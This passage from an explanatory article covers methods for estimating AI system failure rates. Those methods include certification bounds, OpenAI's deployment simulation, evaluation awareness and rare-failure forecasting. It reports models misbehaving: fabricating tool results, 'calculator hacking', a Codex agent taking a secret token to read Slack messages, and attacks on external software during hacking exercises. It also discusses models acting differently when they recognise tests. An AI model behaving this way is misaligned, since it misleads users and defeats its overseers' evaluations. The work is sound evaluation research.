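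The bound on the failure rate applies to real use only if the test cases match it. Suppose requests in Portuguese during heavy delays make up 1% of what passengers send but never appear in the tests. The assistant could fail on every one of them, a failure rate of 1% in real use, and still pass all 3,000 tests.

Missed failures and false alarms both matter. If the grader misses 30% of failures at random, the evaluator needs about 4,300 tests with no recorded failures to show what 3,000 would have shown with a perfect grader. If it misses every failure of one kind, such as refunds that the assistant reports but never pays, no number of tests will reveal them. A grader that wrongly fails 1 good run in 1,000 will flag about three in 3,000, so a system with no real failures would probably still appear to have some. A person can remove these false alarms by checking each flagged run, but finding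 missed failures requires checking runs that the grader passed.

Counting crashes also takes judgment. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's crashes with those that human drivers had reported to the police. Companies had to tell the federal government about far smaller incidents, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. On this basis, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles.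 The study supports Waymo's claim from outside the company, but it relies on Waymo's own count of its miles, and a looser or stricter reading of the descriptions would change the figure.

The last assumption fails when the system is updated. A clean record applies only to the version tested, so strictly the count returns to zero when a provider replaces the model behind the airline's assistant. An airline that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for a new version every month needs 36,000 clean tests a year.

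Pooling the versions saves tests but weakens the claim. If six versions each pass 500 tests, the combined 3,000 show that the average failure rate across the six is below 0.1%. The newest version has only its own 500 tests, so its rate could be as high as 0.6%. Waymo pools its software releases this way, explaining that smaller groups would give less statistical power. Its mileage has grown quickly, so recent releases make up most of the total and pooling is less misleading than it would be for a fleet of constant size. Pooling could still hide a fault introduced in the latest update. The airline can reuse old results more safely if it can show that a change could not have affected them, but this is hard to show for a retrained model.

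### Certifying a failure rate for regulators

Levy and Perl want regulators to require a calculation of this kind before a high-risk system goes on sale. They note that the European Union's AI Act and similar rules require evidence of safety but set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. In their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate if the bound is no higher than δ, and needs a new one after any material update. An outside laboratory could repeat the test because it doesn't require inspecting the model's parameters.

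Separating the two decisions is the most useful part of the proposal. The number of wrong refunds or missed pedestrians that the public should accept is a political question. A developer who sets that limit after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets.

The statistical part is weaker. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to lie from the true average. At confidence C, the true failure rate is at most

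observed rate + √( ln(1/(1 − C)) / 2n ).

Under Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 1.5/δ² tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below δ. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 1.5 million tests, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure bound. The inequality holds for any scores within a fixed range, so it must allow for the most variable case, a system that fails half the time. Results vary much less when failures are rare, but this form of the inequality does not take that into account.

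Levy and Perl acknowledge that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. They suggest a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence as an example but give no sample size. Meeting that limit would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples under the formula, compared with 4.6 billion tests without a failure under the zero-failure bound. For ordinary tests that a system either passes or fails, a regulator could use the zero-failure bound, or its extension for a few failures, without losing rigour.

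The tools RoMA and gRoMA estimate failure rates from a model's confidence scores instead of counting passes and failures. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong label for each copy. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong label would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA averages the RoMA scores of many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in that average.

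The fitted curve lets RoMA assign a probability to failures that never occurred in the sample, but the estimate is accurate only if the curve fits well at its extreme end. In one check against an exact count, with random typing errors in text, RoMA estimated the model's accuracy at 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is close enough for most purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Results for language models with such typing errors also often fail the test for a normal distribution, in which case the formal guarantee does not hold.

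Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's emergency braking system but report no measurements from one. Their example also compares a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation with a failure probability per altered image, even though the units differ. If the camera delivers ten images a second and any misread image counts as a failure, the hourly limit allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Since gRoMA starts from images that the model already classifies correctly, its score also leaves out pedestrians that the model misses in unaltered images.

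## Drawing test cases from real use

Running more tests reduces random error, but it does not correct for a mix of test cases that differs from real use. Suppose the airline's assistant fails on 1% of requests on normal days and 20% of requests on days with heavy delays. Requests from those delay days make up 2% of the test cases but 15% of what passengers send. The tests give a failure rate of 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%, while passengers see 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 3.9%. Increasing the number of tests from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the 95% margin of error from about 0.7 percentage points to about 0.07, but the estimate stays near 1.4%.

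An airline that knows how often heavy delays occur can correct this by giving more weight to its results from bad days, but the method works only for conditions that someone recorded.

### A lower bound on the error

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large the error can be when a system's behaviour depends on a "trigger", a condition that is rare in the tests but common in use. For example, snow is a trigger for a car tested mostly on dry roads but driven where it snows all winter.

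The proof compares two systems. One is safe everywhere, and the other behaves identically except when the trigger is present. The evaluator draws test cases at random, sees only the outputs, and estimates the system's average loss in deployment, where each case has a loss between 0 and 1. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

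Here m is the number of tests, ε is the probability that a test case contains the trigger, and δ is the probability that a deployment case does. L is the difference in average loss between cases with the trigger and cases without it. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, L is the difference in failure rates.

The term (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that no test contains the trigger, in which case the results do not distinguish the two systems. Their losses in deployment differ by δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses is off by at least δL/2. An evaluator who cannot tell the systems apart makes this error half the time. Multiplying the two halves gives the factor of 1/4.

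Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of 100,000 test cases (ε = 0.00001) and half of deployment cases (δ = 0.5), and always causes a failure that would not otherwise occur (L = 1). After 10,000 tests the bound is

(0.5 × 1 / 4) × 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The evaluator's position is actually worse than that. Without having met the trigger, the evaluator cannot tell whether the failure rate is 0 or 50%, and the safest guess, 25%, is wrong by 25 points either way.

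The evaluator would need about 300,000 tests from the same source for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, while ten cases drawn from real use would have a 99.9% chance.

This is a worst-case result. Srivastava constructs the unsafe system for the proof and says the bound does not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The proof also assumes that the system shows no sign of the problem when the trigger is absent. But a car that drives badly in snow would probably have some trouble in sleet too, and a tester might notice that.

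### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Once a system is in use, its developer has a record of what people ask it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses conversations with one ChatGPT model to forecast how often the next one will misbehave. The method, called deployment simulation, has six steps.

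1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, running in software that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each kind, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit the results.
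5. The grader checks the replies. The share with each kind of failure is the forecast for the release.
6. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Suppose a passenger asked the airline's assistant for a later flight, received two options, and wrote "the second one, and refund the difference". The simulation would keep these messages and have the new model answer the last one. The passenger never responds to that answer, so the method misses problems that develop over several exchanges with the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's forecasts.

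The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. A GPT-5 model checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecast would miss failures that occur mainly when people upload documents.

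In the main trial, on GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two cheaper ways to forecast. One uses OpenAI's existing test set of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the content categories and consists of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model.

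The simulation predicted well whether a failure would become more or less common. Across nine content categories and three releases, the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Part of that gap comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change for all three releases and were wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right about 9 of the 10 large changes and the difficult prompts about 7. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right about 20 and the difficult prompts about 16.

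The forecasts of actual rates varied in accuracy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger, as these examples from the GPT-5.4 trial show.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
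|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

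Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers committed to a statistical test of whether the simulation beat the assumption of no change. The test scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, then averages the scores over the categories. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test gave no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). An earlier calculation had given p = 0.20, but a transcription error had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. A second test favoured the simulation over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count it as confirmatory because they corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

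Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer deciding on a release cannot tell which categories will change that much, only which forecasts differ from the current rate. In the GPT-5.4 trial, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's rate in use by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them. It is safer to compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, as Williams and colleagues did to predict directions, because a bias common to both simulations largely cancels out.

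Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some failures are hundreds of times more common than others and tend to stay that way. Last year's rates would therefore also correlate well with this year's.

The audit for unknown failures has had one success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulation of that release, they found that the audit would have exposed the behaviour beforehand. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the audit finds anything that appears at least ten times. Detecting one fairly common behaviour is little evidence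 for that assumption, and rarer failures need other methods.

### Changed requests or an unrealistic simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the simulated software does not work like the real product. To separate these causes after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues ran it on the openings of its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The difference between the two simulated rates measures the effect of changed requests. Any remaining difference between the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own openings and its rate in real use comes from the simulated environment.

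Suppose the forecast for some failure is 10 per 100,000, the simulation on the new model's own openings gives 15, and the real rate is 60. Changed requests make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5 and the environment by a factor of 4, so the total error is a factor of 6. The two errors can also offset each other. If the figures were 10, 40 and 20, changed requests would make the forecast too low by a factor of 4 and the environment would make it too high by a factor of 2, so the forecast would be half the real rate.

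The environment caused more of the largest errors than the requests did. With a perfect environment, the largest error in the GPT-5.4 trial would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this, but the study includes no forecasts made after the fix. Removing personal details may also distort results. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's pre-release tests, that this step caused false alarms about fabricated facts. The company calls the whole method "still experimental".

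This is fairly good news, since developers can fix their software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the four releases were similar products. If the airline's new assistant can also book hotels, last month's conversations will contain almost no requests for hotels, so a simulation based on them will barely test how the assistant handles those requests.

The rates changed even without a new product. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during these periods, so changing requests are only one possible reason. Williams and colleagues had drawn openings from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

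### When the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell that someone is testing it, or says it believes so. A model that behaves well only during tests would closely fit Srivastava's proof, with real use as the trigger.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Finally, they looked for metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The table includes tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, and for reward hacking, in which it earns a good score without doing the task properly.

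| Source of conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
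| OpenAI-Proof QA (difficult questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests, including a private programming benchmark not shown in the table. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". In most of the 5.4% of real conversations that it labelled as tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

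If a model misbehaved whenever it took a conversation for real, and recognised tests as well as GPT-5.2 does, these figures imply that it would take only 1 in 10,000 scheming tests for real use (ε = 0.0001), but 94.6% of real conversations (δ = 0.946). By the lower bound, with L = 1, the expected error after 1,000 such tests would still be at least 0.21. If the tests used openings from real conversations, the model would misbehave in about 95% of the simulated replies, so the first few would reveal the problem.

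There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 is such a model. Recognising a mathematics exam does no harm if the model simply answers the questions. The concern is greater in tests of honesty or obedience, where the averages combine very different results. Nearly all the mentions of testing in the scheming tests came from one set of about 6,000 runs, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. It mentioned being tested in 44% of those runs, but in none of the runs in several other sets.

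Models also showed slightly less evaluation awareness in the simulation than in real use on all three measures. One participant in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more often in real use than in a simulation without simulated tools.

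### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The old state of those systems may no longer exist. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems could cause the leaks and deletions that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original run, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and read network services without changing them. To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the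 same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

One judge could not tell those runs apart, but the agent inside the simulation may still notice the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of Astra on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The judge took the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's result. But Sol's rate was also well above that of the original work, which suggests that the simulation contained some clues.

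In this simulation, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving out the tasks on which either model showed awareness made little difference: Astra then had 57% fewer flags than Sol, instead of 53%. This is reassuring, although it excludes only the tasks on which the models put their awareness in writing.

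The simulation also produces cases to study. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer flags overall.

The developer can replay only tasks whose files and conversation it can restore, so the tasks in such a simulation are not a random sample of agents' work. Tasks that depend heavily on live systems are probably the hardest to restore, and mistakes in those tasks may do the most damage. OpenAI also describes the results as evidence about use inside the company, where the work differs from its customers' work.

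Evaluation awareness was much more common in conventional tests of Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found references to being tested in the model's reasoning in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way about whether the model was aligned.

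Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked external software projects that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, these runs are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The institute has not yet established whether this is so.

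### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators generally cannot see users' private conversations with a company's AI system. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the chats.

Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given failure less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

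Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the prediction is 10 failures per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. This is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a model meets a limit. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents than for the rest. WildChat contains little agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

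Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar failures only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the model's doubts, roughly tripled.

Anyone can use public data to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat openings to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings of those eleven were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults.

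They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so the similar ranking does not rule out a shared bias.

All the evidence that WildChat predicts failure rates accurately comes from comparing it with ChatGPT's private records, and WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI models. Nobody has shown that it works equally well for another company's products. Other developers would have to run the same comparison on their own records to check this, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to do so.

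## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a deployment simulation of 1 million, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ ≈ 0.095 for n = 1,000,000. A product that handles 100 million conversations a week would produce it about ten times a week. Ruling out a failure rate this high takes about 30 million conversations without the failure, by the zero-failure bound.

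Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their simulations. To get past it, an evaluator needs more information than a count of failures. The evaluator could, for example, measure how close the model came to failing in the tests it passed, or make failures more common in the tests in a way that can be corrected for afterwards.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply the next time. The elicitation probability is the chance that a model's answer to a particular request shows a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps.

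1. The evaluator measures the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. The evaluator converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score can take any value, while p always stays between 0 and 1, so no forecast can exceed 100%.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, the evaluator estimates the survival probability S, which is the share of all requests that would score higher. For the third-highest score among 1,000 requests, S is about 3 in 1,000.
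4. The evaluator fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points and extends it to rarer requests.

Let Q be the score that one request in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so

−ln n = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

The original paper has a minus sign before b in this formula, which appears to be an error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has a plus sign.

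Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. For one request in 100,000, Q = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68) ≈ −0.72, which converts to p = exp(−exp(0.72)) ≈ 13%. The formula as printed gives 99%.

| One request in | Elicitation probability above | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
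| 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | 2.05 | −0.72 |

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be about 4%, and if it had been 2%, the forecast would be about 29%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

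The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values, shows that under fairly general conditions such maxima approach one of three types of distribution. ln S becomes a straight line at high scores for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue for this type by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training, but their main evidence is that the line often fits.

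### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. For each request, they measured the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They calculated this from the tested model's word probabilities, without generating any replies. They then used the results for 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

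The forecast, which extrapolates from the ten highest scores, was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit to all the scores. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), against 2.4 (about 250) for the log-normal fit. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% success rate, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

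The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. This test is better evidence for the method, but it took at least a million replies.

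The main danger can come from many low-risk requests rather than the single worst one. If a deployment receives 100,000 requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

None of these tests checked a forecast against a real deployment. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source. A forecast for a billion requests would extend the line much further than anyone has tested it.

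### When the sample lacks a kind of request

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tried. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about 60.

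Their analysis divides the forecast error into three parts. Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make a forecast based on ten points slightly too high. If the true relationship curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test sample lacks a rare, dangerous kind of request, the forecast is too low, possibly by a large factor.

To study this last error, the researchers built a game in which users try to extract a secret password from a model. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against that model. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. If the sample contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the weaker attacks. A better curve could not fix this, because the scores of weak attacks may give no information about the strong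 ones. The trigger in Srivastava's proof creates the same obstacle.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training against a risk score could teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. But in a check of 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model, the original leaked the password 388 times and the trained version never did. The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare attacks, so it does not help with a kind of attack that nobody has collected.

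### Oversampling and correcting for it

If the airline suspects that refunds on partly used tickets cause most of its assistant's failures, it can test these refunds more often than they occur in real use. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, draws a chosen number from each, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of real use. Importance sampling gives every case its own probability of selection. If a case x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the tests, each failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. Averaging these weighted failures over all the tests estimates the failure rate in real use. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies importance sampling to language models.

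Suppose partly used tickets account for 1% of real requests, and the airline makes them half of its 2,000 tests.

| Kind of request | Share of real use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures found | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly used ticket | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The uncorrected failure rate is 51/2,000 = 2.55%. The corrected rate is 2.98/2,000 ≈ 0.15%.

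The single failure among the other requests adds about twice as much to this estimate as the other 50 failures combined. Without it the estimate would be 0.05%, and with two such failures it would be 0.25%. If the other requests never fail, a plain random sample would need about 105,000 tests to be as precise as this method. If they do fail occasionally, the airline has made its estimate worse by testing them less.

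Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured this risk with ordinary classifiers. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 checked cases, importance sampling guided by a poor score was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. Dividing the cases into groups and using the same score within each group raised this to 1.65 times. On a set of handwritten digits, however, importance sampling alone was more efficient than the combination (3.44 times compared with 2.20).

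An evaluator who does not know where failures are likely can use early results to find out. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems with varied names and numbers. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% takes 10 million random samples. But the failures clustered around particular values. In one juggling problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their program starts with random problems, shifts towards values that have produced errors, and corrects the final estimate with importance weights. For the same precision, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling in the best case, and 4 to 16 times fewer in another problem.

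The program can shift only after a failure has occurred. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem for which they observed too few failures. The mathematics problems also have known answers and a short list of values to vary, which most requests to an airline lack.

### Making the model fail more often

Importance sampling can also change the model's replies while keeping the request fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 varied replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

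To avoid generating so many replies, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal signals, a technique called activation steering. They generated replies with the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. For example, if 100 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original model is on average a thousandth as likely to write them, the estimated elicitation probability is 100 × 0.001/500 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

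The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are below 1 in a billion, and nobody has checked those by counting failures. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful, and when failures are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can exceed the true failure rate.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who asks the same thing. The researchers used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were good. But they split the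 rewordings at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

A developer that has versions of a model from before and after safety training can use the difference between them to estimate rare failure rates. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) blends a model's word probabilities with those of a less safe variant. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reverses the effect of the training and continues past the original model until failures are common, then extrapolates the failure rate back to the trained model.

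One of their models had learned to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. A test of 2,000 runs usually showed no failure. With the reversed training effect applied at 5.5 times its strength, 124 of 1,024 runs failed, or about 12%. If the rate fell fivefold with each of the 5.5 steps back to the trained model, that model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000 runs. If the rate fell only fourfold, the model would fail about 5.9 times in 100,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the slope. The researchers estimate the slope from the word probabilities of the failed runs. In 37 of 41 checks, their estimate of the failure rate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

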